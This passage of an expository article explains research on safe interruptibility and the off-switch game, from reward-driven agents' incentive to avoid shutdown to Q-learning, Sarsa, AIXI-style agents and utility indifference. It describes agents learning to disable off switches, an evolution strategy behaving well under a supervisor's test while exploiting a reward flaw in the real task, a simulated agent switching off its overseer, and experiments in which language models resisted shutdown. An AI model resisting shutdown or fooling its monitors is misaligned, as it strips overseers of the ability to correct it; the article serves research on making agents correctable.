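# Safe interruptibility and the off-switch game in universal AI research

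## Why an agent that seeks reward might resist being stopped

Safe interruptibility and the off-switch game are two mathematical treatments of how to build a machine that pursues a goal well and still lets people stop it. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong asked when an agent that learns by trial and error can be interrupted repeatedly without learning to avoid interruption. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues reworked an earlier model in which a robot, unsure of what a person wants, may leave a decision to that person. Both papers come from researchers whose work is close to Marcus Hutter's theory of universal artificial intelligence, which describes an idealised agent meant to act well in any environment that a computer could simulate.

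The usual illustration of the problem is a chess robot. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture he gave the year before, pointed out that a robot can't play chess once someone has turned it off. Any course of action that leads to being turned off therefore scores very badly by the robot's own measure, so the robot will act to prevent it. This doesn't require a survival instinct. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an online reference article, describes a paperclip-making machine that resists being switched off only because it expects to make fewer paperclips afterwards. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reported that his nine-year-old nephew could explain the logic to friends, while adults in his lecture audiences stood up, red in the face, to dispute it.

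Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues argue more generally in *Corrigibility* (2015) that almost any utility function (a numerical score for outcomes) gives an agent that maximises it a reason to prevent its own shutdown. They note that programmers can easily make a simple machine stop at the press of a button, but that the problem becomes difficult when the machine is capable enough to consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking the button, talking its programmers out of pressing it, or building other machines that have no button. The philosopher Thornley later reduced the shutdown problem to three requirements: the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, it does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and it otherwise pursues its goals competently. The third requirement is needed because a machine that never does anything would meet the first two.

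An agent can learn to resist being stopped without planning to or knowing what an off switch is. In Orseau and Armstrong's example, a warehouse robot can stay indoors and sort boxes for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in for a reward of 1, because carrying matters more to the owners. But it rains half the time, and when it does a person has to hurry out, shut the robot down and carry it indoors, and the robot gets 0. Outdoor work therefore earns the robot 0.5 on average, which gives it more reason to stay in and sort. The owners chose the right rewards for the job they wanted done, but their interruptions changed what the robot earns for doing it. Deleting the interrupted episodes from its training data isn't a safe fix, since that is likely to introduce a bias of its own.

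This robot has only come to favour indoor work and has not disabled anything. Orseau and Armstrong were worried about the same pressure acting on a robot that can reach its own off button.

### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent works out how to behave from a numerical reward. Time runs in steps. At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation, which carries a reward (between 0 and 1 in Orseau and Armstrong's set-up). The sequence of actions and observations so far is the history. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its next action, given that history. The value of a policy is the total future reward to expect from following it, with later rewards counted for less:

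value at step t = expected total of r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …

Here r(t) is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1.

Some made-up numbers illustrate the chess robot's motive. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If someone switches the agent off for good after three rewards, the total is only 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Suppose the agent can disable the switch in its first step by giving up that step's reward, which leaves it with 0.9 × 10 = 9. Leaving the switch alone is worth 10 − 7.29q, where q is the chance that the person uses it, so disabling the switch has the higher expected value once q exceeds about 0.14. For a more far-sighted agent, with γ at 0.99, the threshold drops to about 0.01.

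A planner with a good model of the world can do this sum in advance. A learner has to estimate values from what happens to it, and two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, do so in slightly different ways. Both suit environments in which the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on anything earlier (a Markov decision process). Both keep a table whose entry Q(s, a) estimates the value of taking action a in state s and carrying on from there. Usually they pick the action with the highest entry, and now and then they act at random in order to explore. When action a in state s has produced reward r and led to state s′, each algorithm moves the old entry part of the way, by a fraction α called the learning rate, towards a fresh estimate:

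Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·max Q(s′, b)], with the maximum over all actions b

Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·Q(s′, a′)], with a′ the action the agent actually takes next

Only the last term differs. Q-learning uses the entry for the best action available in the new state, whether or not the agent takes it, while Sarsa uses the entry for the action the agent took. Suppose the new state offers one action with an entry of 1 and another with an entry of 0, and the agent takes the worse one while exploring. If the old entry is 0.9, r = 0, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, Q-learning computes 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.9, which leaves the entry unchanged. Sarsa computes 0.45 + 0 = 0.45, which halves it.

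Researchers call Q-learning an off-policy method because it can learn the value of the best behaviour while the agent follows another, whereas Sarsa is on-policy because it learns the value of the behaviour the agent actually follows. Under standard conditions, both methods learn the same values if random exploration fades away slowly enough that the agent keeps trying every action. They learn different values when the unusual actions come from an operator who keeps taking over the controls, because Sarsa counts the takeovers as part of the behaviour it evaluates.

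### Agents for every computable world

The guarantees for both algorithms assume a finite set of states and an agent that can always get from any state to any other. Real environments may not meet these conditions, and Hutter's theory doesn't require them. The theory centres on AIXI, an agent described in a series of papers that led up to his 2005 book. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, presents AIXI as a mathematical model of a superintelligent agent. AIXI starts by assigning a probability to every environment that a computer program could generate, with more weight on shorter programs. After each observation, it uses Bayes's rule to raise the probability of environments that predicted the observation and lower that of the others. It then takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward across all the environments that are still possible. No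 computer could carry out this calculation, so AIXI serves as a theoretical standard. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, call it the most intelligent agent, if intelligence means the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. If great capability alone made an agent resist interruption, a universal agent such as AIXI should resist it.

It takes some care to say what learning well means for such an agent. It starts out ignorant and will make mistakes, some of them irreversible, so nobody can fairly hold it to the total that a fully informed agent would have earned from the beginning. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, make the comparison from wherever the learner has got to. Write V(t) for the value of the agent's own policy from the history it has reached at step t, and V\*(t) for the value of the best policy from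 that same history. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class under study,

V\*(t) − V(t) → 0 as t → ∞

and weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap vanishes on average:

(1/n)·[the sum of V\*(t) − V(t) for t = 1 to n] → 0 as n → ∞

A weakly optimal agent may keep making serious errors forever, as long as they take up a shrinking share of its time. This allows it to keep exploring.

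Lattimore and Hutter needed the weaker standard because no agent can meet the strong one in all deterministic computable environments, at least when the discounting is also computable. Their proof uses a world with two actions, where "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of "down" in this world. A second world is identical up to that point, but in it a long enough unbroken run of "down" makes every further "down" give a reward of 1. The agent sees exactly what it would have seen in the first world, so it never makes such a run, and it gets a value of at most 1/2 when at least 3/4 was available (on a scale where a constant reward of 1 has value 1).

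AIXI is not even weakly asymptotically optimal. Hutter had conjectured that it was, but Orseau proved that it eventually stops exploring. Lattimore and Hutter constructed a different universal agent, also incomputable, that is weakly asymptotically optimal under ordinary discounting, and Orseau and Armstrong later made this agent interruptible. Lattimore and Hutter concede that, under both definitions, an agent that enters a "hell" it can never leave counts as optimal from then on, because no policy starting there could do better. Asymptotic optimality describes learning in the long run and does not protect against disasters along the way.

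### Four approaches to the problem

The earliest technical proposals tried to remove the agent's incentive to resist shutdown by adjusting its goal. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes a person holding a detonator as a safeguard against an AI that might turn on people. A clever AI would target the detonator. The paper's remedy is to correct the AI's utility function so that, given any history up to the critical moment, outcomes with an explosion have the same utility on average as outcomes without one. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) adapts this method to an agent whose programmers replace its values over time, so that the agent gains nothing by preventing or causing the replacement.

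Soares and colleagues applied the same kind of correction to a shutdown button and found two faults. Their agent would not give up any reward, however small, to make sure that machinery it builds also obeys the button. It would also "manage the news". If it receives 10 when a coin lands heads and nothing when it lands tails, it expects 5 from watching the toss. If it first builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, it expects 10, because the correction credits the pressed case with whatever the agent expects in the unpressed case, which now contains only heads. Orseau and Armstrong changed where the intervention acts. *New paper* (2016), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains that safe interruptibility seeks agents indifferent to changes in their policies, whereas the earlier work sought indifference to changes in their goals.

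Wängberg and colleagues list four approaches. The indifference approach makes being stopped irrelevant to what the agent tries to achieve. The ignorance approach designs the agent so that it cannot learn that anyone might shut it down or alter it. The third, which they label "suicidality", makes the agent prefer shutdown, so that it switches itself off as soon as it is able to do damage. One version gives an AIXI-like agent only negative rewards, and because ceasing to exist counts as zero reward, that is the agent's best outcome. The uncertainty approach makes the agent unsure of what people want but lets it believe that they know, which gives it a reason to let them decide.

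These approaches overlap. Everitt and colleagues classify Orseau and Armstrong's algorithms under indifference but use one of them, Q-learning, to illustrate ignorance. They also cite a later result of Armstrong's that indifference and ignorance are equivalent in a certain sense. Uncertainty differs more from the other two because it is the only approach in which the agent can benefit from human judgement. The following comparison uses safe interruptibility as the example of indifference and the off-switch game as the example of uncertainty.

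The two papers draw on Hutter's theory to very different degrees. Laurent Orseau, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, had worked on universal agents for years. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Muehlhauser (2013) interviewed him about papers that used AIXI-like models, many of them written with Mark Ring. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) had described a universal agent that seeks to explore its world instead of collecting reward. Stuart Armstrong was at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and a research associate of MIRI. Orseau and Armstrong's joint paper takes its general setting from Hutter's book and its test of success from Lattimore and Hutter.

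Hutter wrote the 2017 paper with Elliot Catt and Tom Everitt, his colleagues at the Australian National University, and Tobias Wängberg and Mikael Böörs of Linköping University in Sweden. The paper grew out of a MIRIx workshop and shares the other paper's concerns, but it contains no AIXI-style agent. Its robot does not learn and makes a single decision, knowing only the probability that one proposed action would be good or bad for the person.

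## First view: an agent should not learn from being interrupted

To keep the warehouse robot from learning from the owners' rescues, Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a forced change in the agent's policy rather than an event in its environment. The agent still receives its usual observations and rewards, but a different rule temporarily picks its actions, as if the agent had decided to behave differently. The robot can then attribute the zero reward to stopping, the action it took, without changing its estimate for carrying boxes.

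### The interruption scheme

An interruption scheme has three parts. The initiation function I(h), with values from 0 to 1, determines whether to call for an interruption after history h. It might equal 1 when the robot's sensors detect a cliff edge, or when an operator sends a signal by remote control. The compliance probability θ(t) is the upper bound on the chance that the override takes effect at step t. The interruption policy σ picks the actions during the override, for example by backing away from the edge or stopping all movement. If π is the base policy, which the agent would follow if nobody ever interrupted it, then the agent takes action a after history h with probability

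INT(π)(a | h) = θ(t)·I(h)·σ(a | h) + [1 − θ(t)·I(h)]·π(a | h)

Suppose the robot is at the cliff edge, with I(h) = 1 and θ(t) = 0.9. If the base policy steps forward with probability 0.8 and σ never does, the robot steps forward with probability 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08.

The compliance probability is the chance that the agent obeys once somebody has pressed the button, so it is part of the agent's design rather than its environment. It is unrelated to how often people press the button.

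Designers can wrap any policy in this way. Safe interruptibility is a further condition on what the agent learns inside the wrapper: despite repeated interruptions, it should come to act as if it would never be interrupted again. To make this exact, take a history that the wrapped policy INT(π) has produced, overrides included. Write V(t) for the value of following the base policy from step t with no further interruptions, and V\*(t) for the value of the best policy from the same point, also without interruptions. The base policy is safely interruptible in the strong sense if, for every initiation function and every interruption policy, some sequence θ(t) that tends to 1 gives

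V\*(t) − V(t) → 0 as t → ∞

with probability 1, in every environment under study. In the weak sense the gap need only vanish on average. These are Lattimore and Hutter's two standards of asymptotic optimality with one alteration: the interrupted policy generates the experience, and the test applies to the base policy.

### The cost of ignoring interruptions

This definition can exclude the policy that earns the most reward. Orseau and Armstrong show this with an example that has two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In state 1, the agent can take action b, which gives a reward of 0.9 and keeps it in state 1, or action a, which gives a reward of 1 and leads to state 2. In state 2, action a also gives a reward of 1, but interruptions occur in this state and force the agent to take action b, which gives a reward of 0.

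Without interruptions, the best policy always takes a and has value 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. If θ is at least 0.5, an agent that starts in state 1 and always tries to take a gets a reward of 1 immediately, then has at best an even chance of another 1, and can never get more than 1 per step after that. Its value is below 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.75, where the final 0.5 is the most that later rewards can add. An agent that stays in state 1 and takes b forever is never interrupted and gets 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. If interruptions count, avoiding state 2 is therefore the better choice.

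The definition, however, compares that policy's 1.8 with the uninterrupted optimum of 2. The gap of 0.2 never closes, so the avoiding policy is not safely interruptible even in the weak sense. The policy that always tries to take a qualifies, although it collects less reward. Safe interruptibility therefore requires an agent to act on an assumption about its future that may well be false, and to accept less reward as a result.

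### Why the agent must sometimes ignore the button

If θ were 1 from the start, an operator who always stopped the robot at a certain door would prevent it from learning what lies beyond. Its estimates for that part of the world would stay at their initial values, and the base policy might never become optimal. The agent must therefore ignore some interruptions while it learns, but θ has to rise towards 1 because people want a button that works.

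Orseau and Armstrong give two schedules that achieve both. In the first, the rate of random exploration falls as 1/log t while θ(t) = 1 − 1/log t. (Both formulas allow a constant between 0 and 1 in place of the numerator.) The agent still ignores about 7% of interruptions at step one million and about 5% at step one billion, and it would need about 10⁴³ steps to get down to 1%. The second schedule uses n, the number of visits to each state, and sets exploration to 1/√n and θ to 1 − 1/√n, so the share ignored falls to 1% after 10,000 visits to a state. On the nth visit, the chance that the agent explores and also escapes interruption is at least 1/√n × 1/√n = 1/n. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, which guarantees that the agent keeps trying every action. If exploration and the share ignored both fell as 1/n, the product would be 1/n², whose sum is finite, and the agent might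 stop trying some actions.

At step one million, the stop button fails 7% of the time. Because the scheme draws afresh at every step, an operator who holds the button down faces only about a 0.5% chance that the agent ignores it twice in a row. That is good enough for a slow robot in a warehouse, but not for one at a cliff edge, where a single step matters. In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) point out that raising θ this slowly guards against the worst case, an operator who tries to interrupt at every step, and that θ could rise faster in practice. Orseau and Armstrong leave open how much faster it can rise with the guarantees intact.

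The difficulty arises only when an agent keeps learning while people interrupt it. Designers who can finish training first can simply wrap the trained policy in an interruption mechanism.

### Q-learning, Sarsa and a one-term repair

Q-learning is safely interruptible in the strong sense without modification, because its update doesn't depend on which action the agent takes next. Suppose its table for the two-state example already holds the correct uninterrupted values: 2 for action a in either state, 1.9 for b in state 1, and 1 for b in state 2. The agent takes a in state 1, arrives in state 2, and an interruption forces it to take b. Q-learning's new estimate for a in state 1 is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, so nothing changes. The agent also learns from the forced step that b gives a reward of 0 in state 2, which is true and harmless.

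Sarsa uses the entry for the forced action, which gives 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. Its new estimate, averaged over interrupted and uninterrupted visits, is 2 − 0.5θ, which is below the 1.9 for staying put once θ exceeds 0.2. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Sarsa's table converges to the values of the interrupted policy, so in this example Sarsa learns to avoid state 2 and fails even the weak test.

Their repair, Safe Sarsa, changes where one term comes from:

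Sarsa: r + γ·Q(s′, a′), where a′ comes from INT(π)

Safe Sarsa: r + γ·Q(s′, a′), where a′ comes from π

When an override takes over, Safe Sarsa uses the table entry for the action the base policy would have taken in the new state. In the example this action is nearly always a, so the estimate returns to 2. The table then converges to the same values whatever θ is, and Safe Sarsa passes the strong test.

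Both positive theorems require the usual conditions for these algorithms, including a finite environment in which the agent can always get from any state to any other. They also require bounded rewards, a learning rate that shrinks at a suitable pace, and an agent that keeps trying every action in every state despite the interruptions. These conditions fit a simulated warehouse better than a real cliff, because a robot that falls off a cliff can't return to its earlier states.

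### Tests in small simulated worlds

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested the idea in *AI Safety Gridworlds* on two agents that use neural networks instead of tables. In their off-switch environment, the agent crosses a small grid to reach a goal worth 50 points and loses a point at every step. Its path runs through a corridor cell where, half the time, an interruption holds it until the episode ends at step 100, leaving it with about −100 points. The agent can disable the interruptions by taking a detour of a few steps to cross a button.

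A2C, an on-policy method, learned to press the button. Rainbow, an off-policy method that builds on Q-learning, ignored it, as the theorem suggests. The researchers trained each agent for a million steps from each of 20 random starting points and discarded the worst quarter of the runs.

Rainbow's result depended on details of the code. Leike and colleagues had to change their program so that when an override replaced the agent's proposed move ("left") with another ("up"), Rainbow learned from the move that took place. They also turned off a usual feature of Rainbow that adds up the rewards of several real steps before using its estimates, because this feature makes the method partly on-policy.

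Another environment in the same suite shows a drawback of ignoring changes to the agent's own behaviour. The agent can drink whisky for 5 points on its way to gold worth 50, but afterwards it moves at random 90% of the time. Rainbow drinks the whisky because it values the next state as though it could still walk straight to the gold. It learns to avoid the whisky if it uses a Sarsa update instead.

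A further problem arises when several agents learn together. El Mhamdi and colleagues imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over to brake, but never when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Bob's car learns to tailgate, so Adam can no longer brake, even on snow. Because an agent's best policy now depends on what the others do, El Mhamdi and colleagues replace the test of optimality with two conditions. The agents must keep exploring everything, and the way each updates its values must not depend on θ, given the current values, state and action. Q-learners meet both conditions if they observe every agent's actions. Those that see only their own actions meet them only if a signal tells them when any agent has been overridden and they discard those steps. Discarding steps is safe in this model because an override changes only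 which action an agent takes, not what follows from that action. In general, deleting data can introduce a bias.

### What matters is the quantity the algorithm optimises

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that it is wrong to generalize from these results that off-policy methods ignore interruptions and on-policy methods learn to avoid them. Safe Sarsa already fits that rule badly, since it evaluates the agent's current base policy and still does not learn to avoid interruptions. The paper studies a more general model in which some mechanism turns the agent's policy into the actions that actually occur. The mechanism can be an interruption, a safety filter, a damaged motor, or a supervisor who inspects the whole policy before letting the agent act.

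In an ordinary environment, several ways of defining the best policy agree. Once something modifies the agent's actions, they come apart:

- Q-learning looks for values that satisfy an equation containing the best next action. The modification appears nowhere in that equation, so the solution is the best policy for a world without modifications.
- "Virtual Sarsa", in effect Safe Sarsa, takes the next action from the agent's own policy and arrives at the same solution, although it is on-policy.
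- "Empirical Sarsa", the ordinary kind, takes the next action from what really happened. It allows for future modifications but not for one that affects the present action. In some environments it has no stable solution at all.
- Direct reward maximisation compares whole policies by the total reward they earn. Any modification affects that total, so the search favours policies that get round it.

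Evolution strategies, an example of direct reward maximisation, try out many variants of a policy and move towards those that score well, without using any model of states and actions. Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways a learner can work against modifications. It can steer the world towards states where the modifications don't apply, for instance by disabling an off switch, or it can shape its policy so that the supervisor sees no reason to step in. Direct reward maximisation creates an incentive to do both, while empirical Sarsa creates an incentive to do only the first. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa create neither incentive.

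An experiment with a supervisor shows the difference between the cases. The agent chooses between a real task and a simulated one, and 10% of the time it gets the other. In the real task, working honestly gives a reward of 2 and exploiting a flaw in the reward gives 3. In the simulation, the rewards are 0 and 1. Before the agent acts in the real task, the supervisor runs the agent's policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task, with a penalty of 3. An agent that chooses the real task and always works honestly has an expected reward of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8 per episode.

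The table gives the learned policies, their expected rewards under these rules, and the results from slightly altered versions of the off-switch and whisky environments.

| Algorithm | Policy under the supervisor | Expected reward | Disables off switch? | Drinks whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real task, exploits everywhere | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real task, exploits everywhere | −2.6 | No | Yes |
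| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation, exploits everywhere | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Real task, exploits only there | 2.7 | Yes | No |

In the supervisor experiment, all 100 ten-million-step training runs of each algorithm ended in the same policy. For the off-switch and whisky experiments, the paper's main text and appendix give different numbers of runs (15 or 10) and steps (100 million or 10 million). Individual runs of virtual Sarsa also sometimes wavered over the off switch during training.

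The evolution strategy learned to behave well in the simulation so that it could cheat in the real task. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa kept cheating openly and were penalised every time. Langlois and Everitt argue that this may make them preferable, since the overseer can see that the reward is flawed. The last two columns of the table also suggest a trade-off, because the algorithms that leave the off switch alone are the same ones that drink the whisky. In some cases, a designer can avoid this trade-off by recording the action the agent intended instead of the one that occurred. Q-learning then treats the drunken stumbling as part of the environment and learns to avoid the whisky.

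### Policy search and policy gradients

Orseau and Armstrong had left open whether policy-search methods, which adjust a policy directly, can easily be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt conclude that plain evolution strategies learn to avoid overrides. Policy-gradient methods, which raise the probability of actions that turned out well, are harder to classify. A2C, one of these methods, pressed the button. Langlois and Everitt also tested REINFORCE, an early policy-gradient method, on a choice between three actions worth 1, 0 and −1, with a modification that favours whichever actions the policy makes least likely. The evolution strategy learned to put most of its weight on the worst action and earned 0.55 on average. Q-learning and both kinds of Sarsa always chose the best action and got −0.46. REINFORCE split its choices almost evenly between the best two and got −0.54, so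 it neither ignored the modification nor made good use of it. Langlois and Everitt left the explanation to future work.

Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) studied interruptions in policy-gradient training, with a different aim. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, they trained a simulated drone with PPO, a common policy-gradient method, while a supervisor sometimes took over the steering. They used Orseau and Armstrong's scheme with θ fixed at 1. PPO trains an "actor", which chooses actions, and a "critic", which estimates their value. Conrad and colleagues removed the overridden steps from the actor's update, so that it got no credit or blame for moves it had not made, but kept them in the critic's. Rewards earned during an override therefore still count towards earlier actions, much as in empirical Sarsa, and the change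 does not by itself remove a motive to avoid overrides. Such a motive was unlikely to show up in their training, because the takeovers came at times fixed at random in advance and the drone could not prevent them by flying differently.

Collisions became more likely after the supervisor handed back control, because the drone relies on a memory of recent traffic and an override leaves that memory less informative. Networks that receive a signal about the override do better, and the best design cut these collisions by 74%. The drone's learned policy has to take some account of interruptions to recover from them, which is in tension with the aim of an agent that behaves as if they will never happen again.

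*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) tests avoidance more directly in a simulation. A "child" agent earns its own reward and another for serving a "mother", who can interrupt it. It can use a step to switch her off permanently. In the training world, switching her off earns the child more whenever the reward for serving her is less than about 0.82 times the child's own reward. When its own reward was set high, the child frequently switched her off in all five runs of each condition in which she could stop it.

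Some current language models have also resisted shutdown in experiments. However, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that the evidence is too limited to show that future systems would resist shutdown when a catastrophe was at stake.

Practical guidance now calls for more than an agent that has not learned to mind being interrupted. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines interruptibility as operators' ability to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, using mechanisms the agent cannot tamper with. It advises developers to build these mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop. A button that works at any point is incompatible with the 2016 theorems, which require the probability of compliance to stay below 1 while the agent is learning.

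## Does the first view hold for an agent that can learn any computable environment?

The guarantees for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa cover only finite worlds without irreversible mistakes. Orseau and Armstrong therefore looked for an ideal agent that learns to act well in every deterministic computable environment and that people can still interrupt safely. Such an agent would show that great capability alone doesn't make an agent resist interruption.

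### Choosing the agent

AIXI, the obvious candidate, is not safely interruptible. Safe interruptibility has to hold for every initiation function, including one that never triggers an interruption. In that case, it is the same as ordinary asymptotic optimality, which AIXI lacks because it may stop exploring.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a small example of how a Bayesian agent stops exploring. One action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, and the agent starts with a probability of 1/2 that this step never comes. The discount factor is 0.9, and a constant reward of 1 has value 1. At the start there is a 1/4 chance that the second action gives 1 immediately, so trying it is worth at least 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for always taking the first. Suppose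 the agent tries the second action at step 100 and gets 0. The probability that it will never give 1 is now 102/103, and another try is worth at most 102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 ≈ 0.455. The agent therefore takes the first action from then on, even if the second starts giving 1 at step 101.

Lattimore and Hutter's agent never stops exploring. It finds the first environment in a fixed list of all deterministic computable environments that is consistent with everything it has seen, and follows the best policy for that environment. At each step t, it also has a 1/t probability of starting a burst of about log t random actions. Single random actions would not be enough, because some rewards appear only after a long unbroken sequence of actions. The bursts get longer over time because the required length isn't known in advance.

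No program can carry out the search for the first consistent environment, and a cleverer design would not help. For any computable deterministic policy, there is a computable world that runs a copy of the policy and gives a reward of 1 only when the agent's action differs from the copy's, so an agent that follows the policy always gets 0. The result also depends on the discounting. If the agent looks further ahead in proportion to its age, it may repeatedly need to explore for as long as it has already run. Lattimore and Hutter give a discount function of this kind for which no policy, computable or not, is even weakly optimal.

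### Two changes and a theorem

Orseau and Armstrong made the bursts more frequent by starting one at step t with probability √(t + 1) − √t, or about 1/(2√t). This gives about 1,000 bursts in the first million steps, compared with about 14 for the original agent. The bursts take up at most 1.4% of those steps, and their share shrinks towards zero.

More exploration allows the compliance probability θ to rise faster. The original rate would have required θ(t) = 1 − 1/log log t, a schedule that Armstrong (2016) listed in *Corrigibility and interruptibility for various agents* while the joint paper was under review. With the new rate, the logarithmic schedule used for Q-learning also works here, with log(t + 1) in place of log t. At step one million, the agent complies with probability 0.93 instead of 0.62. The slower schedule would reach 0.93 only at a step number with more than 430,000 digits.

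The other change holds the agent's policy fixed between bursts. When a burst ends, the agent picks an environment from its list and follows that environment's best policy until the next burst, even if later observations contradict the choice. At step one million, the next burst is about 2,000 steps away on average. Orseau and Armstrong adopted this rule to simplify a proof, and they expect the theorem to hold without it.

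Their Theorem 18 states that in every deterministic computable environment, this agent is safely interruptible in the weak sense, meaning that the gap between V\*(t) and V(t) goes to zero on average no matter how people interrupt the agent.

### How the proof works

As the agent learns, its chosen environment can only move down the list. It never moves past the true environment, because no observation can contradict the truth. After finitely many changes, the agent therefore settles on one environment, M. M may be false, but nothing the agent ever sees contradicts it. The gap then splits into two parts:

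V\*(t) − V(t) = [V\*(t) − value of M's best policy] + [value of M's best policy − V(t)]

The right-hand bracket is the value lost by exploring. Because of discounting, only bursts that start soon make much difference to the value at step t. By then the agent has started about √t bursts. Even if we count every step in each burst and a slowly growing number of steps before it, the total as a share of t goes to zero as t grows. The average loss from exploring therefore also goes to zero.

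The left-hand bracket is the cost of acting on a false model. Suppose M's best policy fell short of the true optimum by more than some amount ε at a lasting share of steps. M can't then be right about both its own best policy and the truly best one, or it would not favour the worse of the two. Following one of them for H steps must therefore produce an observation that contradicts M, where H depends only on ε and the discount factor. If A actions are available, the chance that a burst starts at step t, escapes interruption for H steps and happens to contain the right actions is at least about

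1/(2√t) × (1/log t)^H × (1/A)^H

Any power of log t eventually grows more slowly than √t, so the sum of these chances is infinite. The agent therefore finds the right sequence with probability 1 and drops M, which contradicts the assumption that it had settled on M. With the original burst rate of 1/t, the sum would be finite for any H above 1, and the agent could keep a false model.

This can take a very long time. Suppose there are two actions, exposing M takes five steps, and an operator tries to stop the agent at every step. The agent then needs more than 10¹⁹ steps before it can expect even one burst to open with the right sequence, compared with about 2,000 if nobody interrupts.

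### Why the guarantee is only weak

Lattimore and Hutter's proof that no agent can be strongly optimal assumes a deterministic policy, which picks one action after each history. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, point out that the proof doesn't cover agents that choose at random. To be strongly optimal, a deterministic agent would have to stop making long runs of test actions, because each run lowers the value of its policy. An agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t keeps exploring forever, even though that probability shrinks to zero.

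Their agent, Inq, uses this to become strongly optimal in all computable environments, including random ones, as long as it doesn't grow ever more far-sighted. Inq is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn from an "expedition", and it decides afresh at every step whether to continue. Lattimore and Hutter's agent also explores at random, but it must finish each burst of exploration it starts, so the value of its policy keeps dropping. The guarantee in Theorem 18 is thus weak because Orseau and Armstrong chose an agent that is only weakly optimal even without interruptions. Cohen and colleagues did not study interruptions, so their proof doesn't settle whether Inq could be safely interruptible in the strong sense.

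### Interruptions that the agent could foresee

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, objects that the approach only changes what happens after an actual interruption, so it would not help with an AI that foresees its first shutdown. He adds that a sufficiently advanced AI that knew about the interruptibility code would have no reason to want to keep it. In his view, the approach suits systems that repeat what worked last time and avoid what didn't.

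That description fits Q-learning and Sarsa, but the agent in Theorem 18 plans ahead. It doesn't plan around interruptions because it calculates as if its own policy will choose every later action. The override is part of the agent's design, and the environments on its list specify only what follows from each action. One of these environments may well predict that a person is about to press a red button, but the agent still expects to lose nothing from the press and gain nothing by disabling the button. This is true whether or not anyone has pressed the button before.

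The guarantee therefore answers the objection about foresight, but only while this assumption is part of the agent's design. It also requires that an interruption do nothing except replace the agent's actions. If the button also cuts the robot's power, the power cut is an event in the environment, and the agent would predict it and try to prevent it like any other loss.

Planning as if no interruption will ever happen is an example of the ignorance approach, which Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call "effective disbelief". They show when it is the same as indifference. Take an event Z whose probability the agent can't affect, and give the agent a fixed reward c whenever Z happens:

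expected reward = P(Z) × c + P(not Z) × (expected reward if Z does not happen)

The agent can influence only the last factor, so it makes the same choices as an agent that believes Z is impossible. An off switch within the agent's reach doesn't meet the condition, because the agent can affect whether anyone uses it. If the agent received a fixed reward c for being stopped, it would seek interruption when c was more than it could otherwise earn and avoid interruption when c was less. Orseau and Armstrong's agent avoids this problem because the disbelief is built into its planning rather than its reward.

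The objection about reflection is harder to answer. In the formalism, no action can alter the override, which applies to whatever policy the agent has. A real program runs on hardware that its own actions might change. Yudkowsky claims only that the agent would have no reason to keep the override code, not that it would have a reason to remove it. An agent that assumes its actions will always take effect expects the same reward with the override as without it, so it might delete the code in passing, for example while rewriting itself to run faster. Armstrong and O'Rourke concede a similar weakness in the corrective rewards that compensate an agent for a change of goals, because an agent that deleted them would neither gain nor lose. They suggest a small adjustment to make these rewards more stable, but Orseau and Armstrong's override has no such adjustment. If the agent came to model itself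 accurately, as a machine that people can override, it would also have a reason to delete the code.

### The cost of never expecting to be stopped

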